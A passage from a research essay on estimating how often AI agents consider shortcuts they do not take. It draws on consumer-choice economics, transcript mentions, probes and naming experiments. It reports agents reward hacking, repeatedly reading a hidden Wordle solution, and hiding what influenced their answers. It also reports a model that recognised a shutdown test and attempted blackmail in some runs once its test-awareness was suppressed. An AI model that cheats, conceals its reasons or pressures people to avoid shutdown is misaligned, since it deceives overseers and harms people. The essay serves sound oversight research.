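The agent named the shortcut or questioned the method in 59.3% of runs, the sum of the first two rows. Adding the general concerns brings the total to 92.4%. The lower figure is the better measure of noticing, because someone analyzing data may worry about overfitting without having found a particular shortcut.

Some agents may have used a shortcut without knowing it. A common prediction method, nearest neighbors, predicts each new row's value from the most similar rows in the training data. An agent that tried this method as a routine step would get an excellent score on the task with near-copies and might never discover why. The choice models assume that a chooser considered whatever it chose, but an agent can choose a method without noticing that it is a shortcut.

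What agents wrote also depended on their instructions. Half the runs included a warning against methods that make the public score misleading. Prasad and colleagues compared 238 matched pairs of runs, one with the warning and one without, in which the agent took the shortcut both times. With the warning, the share of runs in which the agent presented the shortcut as a success fell from 55.5% to 36.6%, and the share in which it questioned the method rose from 9.7% to 26.5%. The warning may have led more agents to recognize the problem, or only to write about a problem they would have recognized anyway.

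Prasad and colleagues measured awareness only in runs that took the shortcut, which is the biggest gap for anyone studying unused shortcuts. The judges also agreed that about 500 runs had no reward hacking, and the agents in those runs may have rejected the shortcut or never found it. Even if every agent that took the shortcut had considered it, φ over the agreed runs could be anywhere from 58%, where agents took the shortcut every time they considered it, to 100%, where they considered it in every run and turned it down in 42% of them. Classifying what agents wrote in the other 500 runs would narrow this range with little effort.

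### Using the same shortcut again

An agent may use a shortcut once by accident, but repeated use is harder to explain that way. Roth and colleagues had three models play ten games of Wordle in a row while remembering the earlier games, and repeated this 20 times per model. The models often played several games before they first read the hidden solution, but after that they almost always did it again. In one trace, Gemini 3.1 Pro noted that a decrypted file had worked in the previous game and checked whether the same approach would work in the new one.

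This is strong evidence that the later uses were deliberate. It is much weaker evidence about the earlier games, in which the model may not have found the file or may have found it and decided not to use it. It also doesn't give the rate at which a model would cheat if someone simply told it about the file. After the first use, the model's context contains both a description of the method and an example of the model using it, which could raise both φ and s*.

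Roth and colleagues call the behavior "addictive", but repetition can also arise because some runs are more prone to cheating than others. Suppose half the runs have a 90% chance of cheating in each game and the other half have a 10% chance, regardless of what happened in earlier games. The average chance is 50%, but among runs that cheated in one game, the chance of cheating in the next is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%.

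### Why silence is weaker evidence than a mention

Most runs without a shortcut contain no clear statement about it, so researchers have to decide how much silence should count. Suppose there is a 0.5 chance that an agent considered the shortcut. If it did, there is a 0.4 chance that it mentions this in its reasoning trace, and if it did not, it never mentions it. Out of 100 such runs, the agent considers the shortcut in 50 and mentions it in 20 of those. The other 30 are silent, and so are the 50 in which it did not consider the shortcut. The probability that an agent considered the shortcut, given that it was silent, is therefore

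30 / (30 + 50) = 0.375.

If the prior probability that the agent considered the shortcut is 0.5, and it had a 0.4 chance of mentioning the shortcut if it did, a mention raises that probability to 1, while silence lowers it only to 0.375. In general, if φ is the prior probability and m is the chance of a mention when the agent considered the shortcut, the probability after silence is φ(1 − m) / (1 − φm).

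More silent runs help only if an agent that considers the shortcut would sometimes mention it. Suppose the agent either considers the shortcut in every run or never does, and that if it does, it has an independent 0.4 chance of mentioning it in each run. Ten silent runs would then lower the probability that it considers the shortcut from 0.5 to about 0.006. But if training has taught the model never to write about such things, it will be silent in all ten runs either way, and the probability should stay at 0.5.

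Mentions can mislead as well. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) points out that a model may mention a cue while checking its answer even though the cue played no part in its reasoning. Similarly, the AppWorld agent copied the name of the "solution" command without treating it as something to use. If an agent that had not considered the shortcut still mentioned it in 10% of runs, a mention would raise the probability that the agent had considered it to 0.8 instead of 1, and no mention would lower it to 0.4. Researchers can avoid many misleading mentions by counting only explicit comparisons and refusals, but they will then miss more runs in which the agent considered the shortcut.

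The rate of mentions also limits what φ can be. If agents mention a shortcut in 20% of runs and there are no false mentions, φ is at least 20%. If m is between 0.4 and 0.9, φ is between about 22% and 50%.

### How often models state what influenced them

To estimate m, researchers need cases where they already know that something affected the model. They usually add a hint to a question and check whether the model's answer changes to match it. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues used a version of this method to show that models often leave such influences out of their explanations. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged influential hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

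*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models. The models answered 498 multiple-choice questions with and without hints that pointed to a wrong answer, and switched to that answer in 10,276 cases. A language model judged that the reasoning trace acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size did not explain the differences.

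If these rates also applied to shortcuts that agents consider, a transcript's silence about a shortcut would lower the probability that the agent considered it from 0.5 to about 0.38 for Seed-1.6-Flash, but to 0.09 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Silence could therefore provide little evidence for one model and quite a lot for another.

However, the rates depend heavily on the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice its score in the earlier one. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgments, and that the model may have changed. Classifying the same traces with a different method gave an overall rate of 82.6% instead of 69.7%.

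Acknowledgment also depended on the type of hint. Models acknowledged a supposed earlier answer of their own in only 35.5% of cases, but an answer key obtained through unauthorized access in 79.4%. This is mildly encouraging for anyone looking for rule-breaking shortcuts in transcripts. But Young also reports an earlier result from Chen and colleagues, who trained models with rewards that hints made easier to earn. The models learned to use the hints but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time, so a shortcut that became routine during training may go mostly unmentioned in a transcript.

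Anyone who sees only the final answer has even less to go on. In a rough keyword search, Young found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of reasoning traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. A missing acknowledgment in this model's final answers is therefore uninformative, because it is missing in either case. This is a practical problem because companies often keep their models' reasoning traces private.

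All these tests measure whether a model mentions something that changed its answer. A shortcut that an agent considers and rejects may not change its actions, so the agent may have less reason to mention it. A model may also choose an action before any sign of the choice appears in the text. For rejected shortcuts, m could therefore be well below the rates for hints. Neither Young's experiment nor BAITBENCH measures m for rejected shortcuts.

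### Asking the agent afterwards

If the transcript doesn't mention the shortcut, a researcher can ask the agent why it did not use it. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, tested how reliable such answers are by planting a known reason. They asked three models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, a list that almost always included Einstein. They then inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning trace that gave a reason to leave Einstein out, worded as if the model had written it. The extreme reason was that the model hated humans, and the plausible one was that pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted Einstein's name.

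The inserted sentences usually worked. Across the three models, the expected item's rate of appearance fell from over 99% to between 7% and 44%. The researchers then asked, "Why didn't you mention Einstein in your list?" These are the percentages of answers that gave the planted reason:

| Model | Extreme reason | Plausible reason |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.9% | 70.9% |
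| Qwen3-8B | 1.0% | 14.2% |

The models usually invented another reason, such as wanting to represent a range of scientific fields. In at least some cases, they could still see the inserted sentence when they answered, because in one answer a model described it as an "emotionally charged instruction" in the model's private reasoning.

Hao and colleagues interpret the results as concealment, which may be too strong. The models had not produced the planted reason themselves, and an answer counted as disclosure only if the model stated the reason and accepted it as its own. The follow-up answers also seem to include cases where the model had listed Einstein, which would lower the disclosure rates, especially for DeepSeek-R1. These objections can't explain a disclosure rate of 1.0% for Qwen3-8B, which left out the expected item more than 90% of the time after the extreme reason. At the very least,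 a model's fluent explanation is poor evidence of what led to its choice.

Asking an agent about a shortcut it didn't take also suggests the shortcut to it. An agent that had never thought of taking another team's credits will think of it when someone asks why it didn't. It can then give a good reason for refusing, such as the lack of approval, and the answer will look just like a report of an earlier decision. A denial is not much more reliable, because "I didn't consider that" may only express disapproval, as it can when people describe the products they considered.

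A researcher can reduce this problem by asking the agent to list every approach it thought of before asking about a specific one. Because software can copy a conversation, the researcher can ask the two questions of separate copies of the agent, so that neither question affects the other's answer. The researcher could also ask a third copy about a decoy, a shortcut that the agent could not have known about during the task. If agents claim to have considered the real shortcut in 60% of runs and the decoy in 50%, most of the claims about the real shortcut could be inventions too.

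## Looking for the option inside the network

Each layer of a language model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for every piece of text. Anyone with access to the model's internals can record these activations, even in runs whose transcript never mentions the shortcut. Unlike asking the agent a question, recording activations doesn't suggest the shortcut to it.

### Training a probe

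An activation probe is a small classifier trained to read one piece of information from the activations. To build one for a shortcut, a researcher runs an agent on many tasks, some with the shortcut and some without, and records the activations h at a fixed layer and moment, such as just before the first command. The simplest probe then fits a list of weights w and a constant b so that

P(shortcut present) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

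is high for tasks with the shortcut and low for the others. The researcher tests the probe on tasks that it was not trained on, because otherwise it could score well just by recognizing familiar ones.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, trained probes on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which had to cross a small grid, collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. In situations excluded from training, before the model began reasoning, the probes correctly identified whether it held the key in 100% of cases and its exact cell in 34.8%, compared with 2.56% for guessing among the 39 cells. By the end of the reasoning, these figures had fallen to 89.5% and 13.1%. A probe that fails to find information at one moment might therefore have found it at another.

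A researcher knows which tasks contain the shortcut but not in which runs the agent considered it. A probe trained to detect whether the shortcut is present can therefore show at most that the network encoded it. A researcher could instead train the probe to predict whether the agent will later mention the shortcut. This may work, since *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (2025) found that activations recorded before the first word of output predict some later behaviors, such as declining to answer. But using such a probe on runs where the agent never mentions the shortcut assumes that considering it produces the same kind of activations whether or not the agent writes about it.

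A successful probe means that the information was available at that point in the network. It doesn't show that the agent treated the shortcut as a possible action, or that the information affected its choice. The probe supports only the first of three claims that *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) separates: that activations contain information about a possible future, that the network worked that future out, and that it influenced the decision.

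Okcu and colleagues give three examples of an agent failing to act on information it could report. In each, the agent walked into a wall, but when asked separately about the same grid, it correctly answered that this direction was blocked. These three cases are only illustrations, and the separate question may have elicited information that played no part in the original decision.

### What a probe can pick up by mistake

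Several controls help to establish what a probe for a shortcut has detected.

| Control | Mistake it can expose |
|---|---|
| Tasks without the shortcut | The probe responds to something these tasks have in common |
| Tasks that contain the shortcut's words, but where it does not work | The probe responds to the words, whatever they mean |
| The same probe trained on random labels | The probe is flexible enough to memorize almost anything |
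| A classifier that sees only the text and the agent's action | The answer can be worked out without the activations |

For the second control, a cloud-computing task could show another team's spare credits but state that transfers are switched off. The input has to reveal this, because the agent's activations can't reflect a difference it had no chance to discover.

The third control follows a 2019 proposal by John Hewitt and Percy Liang. A researcher could assign each command name a random label, A or B, keep the labels fixed, and train a probe to recover them in new runs. If the probe identifies shortcuts with 93% accuracy but also recovers the random labels with 90% accuracy, it can evidently memorize each name's label. Its success with shortcuts is then little evidence that the network marks them as shortcuts.

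Sion used the fourth control when probing a language model for routes it did not choose. The routes were in small worlds described in text, which came in matched pairs. The probe got both members of a pair right in 2.0% of 293 pairs, compared with 19.5% for a classifier that used only the text and the chosen action.

A later test revealed another problem with probes, which can find the unchosen option by elimination. If the agent's only options are an official workflow and a shortcut, a probe that detects that the agent will follow the workflow can correctly label the shortcut as the unchosen option, even if the agent never thought of it.

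To prevent this, Sion built pairs of worlds in which the model made the same choice and had the same two unchosen candidates, but swapped which of the two led onward. A classifier that relies only on what stays the same must give the same answer in both worlds, so it can't be right more than half the time. The probe was right in 52.1% of cases, which is not reliably better than chance (p = 0.18, from 141 families of worlds). The probe had passed checks on information it should have been able to find, but this result doesn't prove that the network held nothing about the unchosen route. The probe may have been applied in the wrong place or used the wrong method.

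Some positive evidence comes from a method that doesn't use a probe. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) compressed activations into a limited set of codes and measured how much knowing one code reduced uncertainty about another. They found that models preserve information about correct continuations that they do not go on to use, to a degree that depended on the task's difficulty and the model's quality. Because the method averages over many prompts, it can't establish whether an agent considered a particular shortcut in a particular run.

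### Forcing a choice partway through

Okcu and colleagues also studied how a preference forms while a model reasons. They first combined the probes' estimates of where the model believed it was with a value for each situation, inferred from the model's choices. The belief-action gap is then

(expected value of the best action) − (expected value of the action taken).

In an invented example, moving right has an expected value of 2.47 and moving up 3.95, so a model that moves right has a gap of 1.48. Across 3,194 decisions in 200 attempts at the grid, the average gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it, even though the probes' estimates of the model's position became less precise. Reasoning seems to have brought actions closer to the inferred preferences without making the model's representation of the grid more accurate. However, in situations excluded from the fit, the inferred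 values predicted only 29.2% of the model's choices before reasoning and 45.2% after it, so some of the gap may be error in the estimated preferences. Even an exact gap would not show whether the model had overlooked the better action or had considered and rejected it.

For a closer look, they interrupted the reasoning at up to 80 points in each of 1,276 decisions from 95 attempts. At each point they added a fixed piece of text that forced an immediate answer, and recorded the probabilities of left, right, up and down. The action the model eventually took had an average probability of 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning and 0.92 in the last quarter.

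The rise was almost identical when measured only at points before the reasoning first mentioned an action as a candidate move. This suggests that a preference for an action can form before the transcript mentions it. However, the rules for detecting mentions did not count phrases such as "cannot go up", so the text may already have been ruling actions out. Also, the preference stopped changing before the first mention in only 37.0% of decisions.

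The preference also settled well before the model announced a decision. Okcu and colleagues found 753 decisions with a concluding sentence that named the eventual action and no mention of another action afterwards. In 99.87% of these cases, the forced choice had stopped changing before that sentence, by a median of 523 tokens (words or parts of words). The median reasoning trace had 1,480 tokens. Part of this lead comes from the definition, since concluding sentences tend to come late, but dating a decision by the sentence that announces it will still usually place it too late.

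The main limitation for studying consideration is that the forced choice lists the options for the model. All four directions were legitimate moves that the model already knew about, so the method measured its preference among them at each moment. In the terms of the choice models, this is closer to s* with every option in the set than to φ. If a researcher interrupted an agent and forced it to choose between "follow the workflow" and "take the other team's credits", a probability of 0.3 for the second would not show that the agent had thought of taking the credits, because the question itself would have supplied the idea.

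A less suggestive method would be to interrupt the agent at the same point, let 100 copies continue freely, and count how many mention or use the shortcut. If 2 do so early on and 40 do so after an error message, the message probably made the shortcut more likely to come up. This count would miss copies that considered the shortcut silently, but it wouldn't suggest the shortcut to them by including it in a list.

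### Edits to the text worked better than edits to the activations

To find out what controlled the choice, Okcu and colleagues changed both the reasoning text and the activations. When they added a sentence claiming that the model's second-favorite action was correct, the forced choice switched to that action in every case where the probability of the eventual action had been below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases where it had been at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the choice in only 9.6% of cases.

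Edits to the activations had much less effect. The researchers chose a stretch of up to 12 tokens from which they could predict fairly well how decided the model was. Adding a direction associated with a particular action produced that action in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as adding a random direction of equal size. Replacing all the activations in the stretch with those from another decision produced that decision's action in 20.8% of cases.

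The activations may still have mattered. The prediction concerned how decided the model was, while the edits were meant to change which action it chose, and these may depend on different parts of the activations. Okcu and colleagues also caution that they tested only certain layers and types of edit. But the result is a good reason not to assume that an agent acts on information just because a probe can read it.

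### Words a model is ready to say

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tried to separate the concepts a model is ready to report from the rest of its activity. They worked mainly with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in the activations at one layer affects the model's tendency to produce each token, either immediately or later in the text. They averaged this effect over a thousand prompts, so that it would reflect a general readiness to say a word and not the word's role in one passage. For activations h, the lens gives

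scores = softmax(W × norm(J × h)),

where J is the average effect of a change at this layer on the final layer, W converts final activations into a score for each token, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The output is a ranked list of words. When the researchers asked the model to think of a sport, the list featured "Soccer" just before the model answered "Soccer". When they swapped the direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby".

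In their most relevant experiment, they recorded the activations that a concept produced and split them into a part they could build from 16 of the lens's word directions and a remainder. The first part made up only about 6% to 7% of the variation. But when they swapped it for the same part of another concept, that other concept moved into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. An equally large swap of the remainder did this in 5% of trials.

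So the method can separate a concept that is ready for report from one that the network merely encodes, at least for simple concepts. An ordinary probe can't do this, because it can draw on either part. A probe for "transfer" might rely entirely on the remaining 93%, which has little influence on what the model reports.

Being ready to report something is still different from using it. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages with an unstated property, such as being in Spanish or having lines of a certain length, and then used the lens's directions to swap that property for another.

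| Task | Property among the top words? | Did the swap change the output? |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language of a passage | Yes | Yes |
| Name a famous author who wrote in that language | Yes | Yes |
| Continue the passage in the same language | Yes | Hardly ever |
| State the length of a line | Yes | Yes |
| Continue a passage and break its lines at the right length | Almost never | No |

The third row shows a property that the model was ready to report but that the task did not need in that form. The last row shows a property that guided the model's output without appearing among the words. Anthropic notes in a summary of the work that speaking fluently and recalling simple facts do not involve these representations either. An agent that had practiced a shortcut extensively during training might therefore use it without the shortcut appearing in the lens.

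### Looking for a rejected option

In one experiment, the model read a record of choices between A and B, was told whether the latest result had made it happy or sad, and had to decide whether to repeat the latest choice or switch. The prompt named both strategies, but only the one that suited the result appeared strongly in the lens. Swapping the relevant directions between the happy and sad prompts reversed the model's choice.

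This is good evidence that the lens found the selected plan and not just words from the prompt. But a weak signal for an unused shortcut could mean that the model rejected the shortcut or never evaluated it, because the model may have compared both strategies and kept only the chosen one in a strongly reportable form.

A blackmail test is closer to the case of an unused harmful strategy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an assistant that reads a company's email and learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. As the model read about the affair, the lens showed "leverage" and the beginning of "blackmail". Just before the model's turn to write, the lens showed "threatening" and "solution". The model did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs.

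The model also seemed to recognize the scenario as artificial. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", the share of runs in which it stated it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180 runs. Blackmail-related words had appeared without this edit, so the edit probably made the model more likely to act on an idea that was already available, rather than giving it the idea.

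But that is not certain, because Gurnee and colleagues did not remove the blackmail-related words. "Leverage" may have been part of a plan, or only an apt description of emails about an affair. One test would be to remove those words as well and compare the result with removing equally strong but unrelated words. If attempts then fell well below 13 while the unrelated edit made little difference, the blackmail words probably contributed to the plan. When the model refuses, its written reasoning is often clearer evidence. In most of the edited runs it still declined, for example because it judged blackmail wrong regardless of its situation.

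Related words can also appear when there is no option to consider. Gurnee and colleagues examined a model that others had trained to cheat on programming tasks. When a user asked it for an ordinary credit-card number checker, with no test to cheat on, the lens showed "fake", "secretly" and "trick" as the model began its answer. Those words seem to reflect a lasting tendency of the model. A researcher who looked only at tasks with a shortcut could mistake them for a sign that the agent had found it, so the comparison with tasks that lack the shortcut matters.

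Mentioning a concept can make it appear in the lens almost as strongly as telling the model to concentrate on it. A concept also appeared more often when the model was told to ignore it than when it wasn't mentioned. A rule that forbids transferring credits could therefore put "transfer" among the top words even if the agent never thinks of making a transfer.

The lens also lists only single tokens, but many shortcuts take several words to describe. It doesn't show how the tokens relate to each other, so "transfer", "credits" and "approval" could belong to a plan to take credits without approval, a decision to ask for approval first, or a memory of the rule.

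### When does a faint possibility count as considered?

In the choice models, an option is either in the consideration set or out of it. But a language model normally assigns a positive probability to every possible next token, and therefore to every possible command. If any positive probability counted as consideration, an agent would consider every command it could write at every step, and φ would always be 1.

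Requiring a minimum probability would avoid this, but the probability of a command depends on its wording as well as on how likely the model is to take that action. A command of 12 tokens that each have a probability of 0.5 has a total probability of about 1 in 4,000. A shorter command that does the same thing could be hundreds of times more likely. A researcher would have to add up the probabilities of all the wordings of a shortcut before comparing the total with a cutoff, and the cutoff would still be a matter of judgment.

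Readings from inside the network have the same difficulty. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model lists of unrelated words and counted a word as present if it ranked in the lens's top 25. About six of the words read so far counted as present when they used each word's best rank across the relevant layers, but only one or two did in any single layer. When the list came from one category, the lens also showed words the model had not yet read, such as "whale" and "submarine" after "shark". Researchers therefore need a stated rule to determine how many options were present and which ones they were.

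A stated threshold is still useful if researchers measure its errors. Suppose a probe fires in 80% of runs where the agent considered the shortcut and in 10% of runs where it did not. If it fires in 17% of new runs, then

φ = (0.17 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.10.

A looser threshold might raise the two rates to 95% and 30%. The probe would then fire in 36.5% of the new runs, and the same calculation would again give a φ of 0.10. The threshold affects how often the probe fires, but not the estimate of φ, as long as the error rates are right.

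Measuring the 80% requires runs in which the agent certainly considered the shortcut. Researchers could use runs in which the agent wrote out a comparison or gave reasons for refusing the shortcut, but the probe may detect those more easily than silent consideration. If the probe fires in only 40% of silent cases, and all the new cases are silent, the same 17% implies a φ of about 0.23.

The alternative is a causal test, which counts a shortcut as considered only if its representation affects the decision. A researcher would weaken that representation, leave the other activations alone, and measure how much the probabilities of the agent's other actions change. The change should be larger than the one caused by an equally large edit to the representation of an unrelated concept. This directly tests whether the agent uses the representation, but the researcher still has to decide how large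 a change counts as consideration.

This test, like deleting the shortcut from the menu, can miss an agent that considers the shortcut and firmly refuses it. Weakening the idea of the shortcut might still change the agent's written reasons or how soon it reaches the official workflow, so a researcher should measure those as well as the final action.

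## Telling the agent that the option exists

A more direct way to find out whether an agent had overlooked a shortcut is to mention it and see whether the agent starts using it. Economists use advertising in much the same way. If an advertisement only tells shoppers that a product exists, the extra sales come from people who would have bought the product if they had known about it.

### Computers that buyers had not heard of

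Goeree (2008), in *Limited Information and Advertising in the US Personal Computer Industry*, applied this idea to home computers. Her data cover 723 models sold by 15 firms between 1996 and 1998. The firms introduced about 200 new products a year, too many for most buyers to have known them all. She combined each model's quarterly sales with the firms' spending on newspaper, magazine, television and radio advertising and a survey of households' purchases and media habits.

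In her model, each household has its own φ for each computer, which rises with the amount of advertising the household is likely to have seen and with the time the computer has been on the market. The exclusion restriction is that advertising affects buyers only through φ. So if magazine advertisements raise a computer's sales mainly among people who read many magazines, and its price and features stay the same, the increase is attributed to more people knowing about the computer, not to people liking it more.

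This assumption raised the estimated markup, which is the share of a computer's price above its production cost. Goeree estimated a median markup of 15% over the three years and 19% in 1998, compared with 5% from a standard model in which every buyer knows every computer. On a $2,000 computer, a 15% markup is $300 and a 5% markup is $100.

The standard model overestimates how much competition each computer faces. Suppose three firms sell identical computers, and each buyer has heard of only one of them. Each firm is then a monopolist and can charge a high price. An economist who assumes that every buyer knows about all three computers would attribute their different choices to random taste, and conclude that a small price rise would drive most of a firm's buyers to a rival.

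Low sales are also easy to misread. Apple's PowerBook G3 was reputedly the fastest notebook in the world when it came out in November 1997, but it sold few units. The standard model attributed the low sales to low unmeasured quality and estimated a markup of about 1%. Goeree's model estimated higher unmeasured quality and a markup of about 11%, because few buyers knew about the notebook but those who did liked it.

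### Advertisements also persuade

Advertisements also try to make people want the product. If they succeed, Goeree's model counts some of that persuasion as awareness. She therefore estimated a rival model in which everyone knows about every computer and advertising makes people like the advertised ones more.

To compare the awareness and persuasion models, Goeree removed the terms for unmeasured quality, which otherwise make any such model match the sales data exactly. The awareness model then predicted the market shares of five of the six leading firms to within 10% of the true figure, and the persuasion model did so for three. The awareness model was also somewhat better at predicting when firms would advertise several computers together. This is modest support for the awareness model, because Goeree had no formal test for choosing between the two. Advertising could also both raise awareness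 and persuade. Goeree notes that a model could in theory include both effects, but that separating them in practice requires suitable variation in the data.

An exclusion restriction sometimes passes a test. In an earlier version of their paper, Abaluck and Adams-Prassl studied hotel searches on Expedia in which the results appeared in random order. Their method allows a variable to affect both consideration and preference, so they could have found that a high position made people like a hotel more. They found that position affected only attention.

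Goeree also had to consider that people who already want a computer may seek out computer magazines. They would then see more advertisements and buy more computers even if the advertisements had no effect. She tested for this using the prices of magazines, newspapers and cable television, which affect what people read and watch but presumably not whether they want a computer. She found no sign of the problem, although the estimates in this test were imprecise.

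### The ratio of two rates

A naming condition tells the agent that an option exists, as Goeree assumed advertising does for a buyer. The agent gets the ordinary task in every run, and in some runs the researcher also mentions the shortcut without asking or urging the agent to use it. In the cloud-computing task, the extra sentence could be "The transfer command moves credits between teams." The researcher chooses at random which runs include it, so the agent can't seek it out the way a keen buyer seeks out magazines and sees their advertisements.

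Suppose the agent is able to use the shortcut, and naming makes it consider the shortcut in every run without changing how willing it is. Then

use when not named = φ × s*

use when named = s*

and dividing the first line by the second gives

φ = use when not named / use when named.

If an agent uses the shortcut in 2% of ordinary runs and in 40% of runs where it is told about the shortcut, φ is 0.02/0.40 = 5%. This means the agent overlooked the shortcut in 95% of ordinary runs, and would have taken it in 40% of those if it had noticed. If telling the agent raises use only from 2% to 2.5%, φ is 0.02/0.025 = 80%, so the agent usually noticed the shortcut in ordinary runs and almost always declined it.

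The second result is much harder to establish. With 1,000 runs in each arm, the estimate of 5% has a standard error of about 1 percentage point, but the estimate of 80% has a standard error of about 24. Reducing that 24 to 5 would take about 22,500 runs in each arm. If an agent never uses the shortcut in either arm, the ratio is 0/0 and φ remains unknown. The named rate is still useful then, because it is direct evidence of what the agent does once it knows the shortcut exists.

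An agent may also fail to consider the shortcut even when the prompt mentions it. Engländer and colleagues' AppWorld agent almost never used the "solution" command, even though a description of the command was almost always in its input. If naming the shortcut makes an agent consider it in only half of runs, the true φ is half the ratio.

The message that tells the agent about the shortcut should not give it any new information needed to use the shortcut, such as a password. Otherwise, the agent might use the shortcut more often because it has become more able to. An experimental arm in which the agent is ordered to use the shortcut can test that ability separately.

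### Permission or a trap

An agent may read more into the extra sentence than the researcher intended. People usually mention things for a reason, so the agent may take the sentence about transfers as a sign that transfers are acceptable. It would then use the shortcut more often than if it had found the command by itself, making the named rate too high and the estimate of φ too low. Or the agent may suspect a test, since few users would point out a way to break the rules. It would then be unusually cautious, making the named rate too low and the estimate of φ too high.

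Let k be the factor by which naming multiplies the agent's willingness. The named rate is then k × s*, so

φ = k × (use when not named / use when named).

If naming the shortcut doubles the agent's willingness to take it in the first example, the true s* is 20% rather than 40%, and φ is 10% rather than 5%. If naming it halves willingness, s* is 80% and φ is 2.5%. Either way, the agent overlooked the shortcut in at least 90% of runs.

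The second example is less robust. If naming halves willingness, φ falls from 80% to 40%, so the agent missed the shortcut more often than it noticed it. Naming can't have doubled willingness, because φ would then be 160%, and it can't exceed 100%. For the same reason, if the ratio is above 1 and the difference is too large to be chance, naming has made the agent less willing. This would be the case if an agent used a shortcut in 2% of ordinary runs but only 1% of runs that name it.

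Without any limit on k, we can infer very little from the two rates. An agent that considers the shortcut in every run (φ = 100%) could also go from 2% to 40% if it takes the mention as permission.

### Willing runs may be the ones that notice

Even if naming the option doesn't sound like permission or a trap to the agent, the ratio can be misleading when consideration and preference are correlated. They are correlated, for example, in an agent that looks for shortcuts only after the official route has failed.

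Suppose a researcher makes the official route fail in 50 of 1,000 runs. Without being told about the shortcut, the agent uses it 20 times, always after the official route fails. When the researcher names the shortcut, the agent uses it in 40 of the 50 runs where the official route fails and in 5 of the other 950.

The overall ratio is 20/45, or 44%. But in the failed runs the ratio is 20/40, so the agent noticed the shortcut in half of them, or about 25 runs. In the other runs the ratio is 0/5, which suggests it hardly ever noticed the shortcut, although five uses are too few to be sure. The true φ across all the runs is therefore closer to 2.5%. The overall ratio was far off because the agent was more likely to notice the shortcut, and more willing to use it, when the official route had failed.

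Researchers can correct for this by calculating φ separately for each kind of run, as long as they fix the kinds in advance. They can't correct for differences they don't know about, but they can still put limits on φ. In the first example, naming the shortcut makes the agent use it in an extra 38% of runs. If naming works only by making the agent notice the shortcut, the agent must have overlooked it in at least that share of runs, so φ is at most 62%. φ is also at least 2%, because the agent used the shortcut in 2% of runs without being told about it and must have noticed it in those runs.

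The ratio is an upper limit on φ if the agent is at least as willing to take the shortcut in runs where it thinks of it unprompted as in other runs. This assumption is reasonable if the agent searches for shortcuts when it is desperate, but it fails if the agent mostly notices them when it is being careful, for instance because it reads all the documentation, including the rules.

| Assumption | φ if use rises from 2% to 40% | φ if use rises from 2% to 2.5% |
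|---|---|---|
| Naming changes only consideration, and willingness is the same in runs with and without the idea | 5% | 80% |
| As above, except that naming may halve or double willingness | 2.5% to 10% | 40% to 100% |
| Naming changes only consideration, and runs with the idea are at least as willing | 2% to 5% | 2% to 80% |
| Naming changes only consideration | 2% to 62% | 2% to 99.5% |
| Naming may change willingness by any amount | 2% to 100% | 2% to 100% |

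When an agent uses a shortcut much more often after being told it exists, this is good evidence that the agent had overlooked it only if the researcher can rule out that the agent took being told as permission. A small increase is still poor evidence that the agent had been noticing the shortcut and declining it.

### Naming without hinting

One way to reduce these problems is to mention the shortcut among several neutral facts. In the cloud-computing prompt, researchers might write that usage reports update hourly, that extension requests take two days, that the transfer command moves credits between teams, and that old logs are in an archive. None of these facts stands out as a suggestion, but the agent is more likely to overlook the shortcut, which makes φ look too high.

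Putting the information in a document makes it look even less like advice from the user and is closer to how an agent would come across a shortcut at work. But the agent may not open the document. Comparing only the runs in which it did would bring back the problem of the keen buyer, because an agent that opens more files may also be more inclined to look for shortcuts. The researcher should either compare all runs in each arm or make sure the document always appears in the agent's input.

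An equally obscure but harmless option is a useful comparison because the agent needs no permission to use it. Suppose naming the harmless option raises its use from 5% to 90%, while naming the forbidden shortcut raises its use from 2% to 40%. The ratio of use before naming to use after naming is then about 6% for the harmless option and 5% for the shortcut, so obscurity alone could explain why the agent missed both. If the harmless option's use instead rose from 45% to 90%, its ratio would be 50%, and obscurity could not explain the shortcut's much lower ratio. Either the agent's values would have kept it from thinking of the shortcut, or naming the shortcut would have sounded like permission.

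To separate these, the researcher can cross naming with an explicit prohibition. Half the runs in each arm would include a general rule, such as "Do not use another team's resources without approval." The rule should not describe the shortcut itself, since that would also name it. These are invented results for two agents that look the same without the rule:

| Agent and condition | Not named | Named | Ratio |
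|---|---|---|---|
| Either agent, no rule | 2% | 40% | 5% |
| First agent, with the rule | 0.4% | 8% | 5% |
| Second agent, with the rule | 0.4% | 1% | 40% |

The rule makes it hard to read the mention as permission. For the first agent, the rule reduces use of the shortcut by the same factor in both arms, so permission probably didn't cause the original rise. For the second, the rule removes most of the effect of naming the shortcut, which suggests that the agent had taken the mention as permission and that φ is nearer 40%. This reading assumes that the rule doesn't change how often the agent thinks of the shortcut. The test also needs many runs, since 0.4% of 1,000 is only four.

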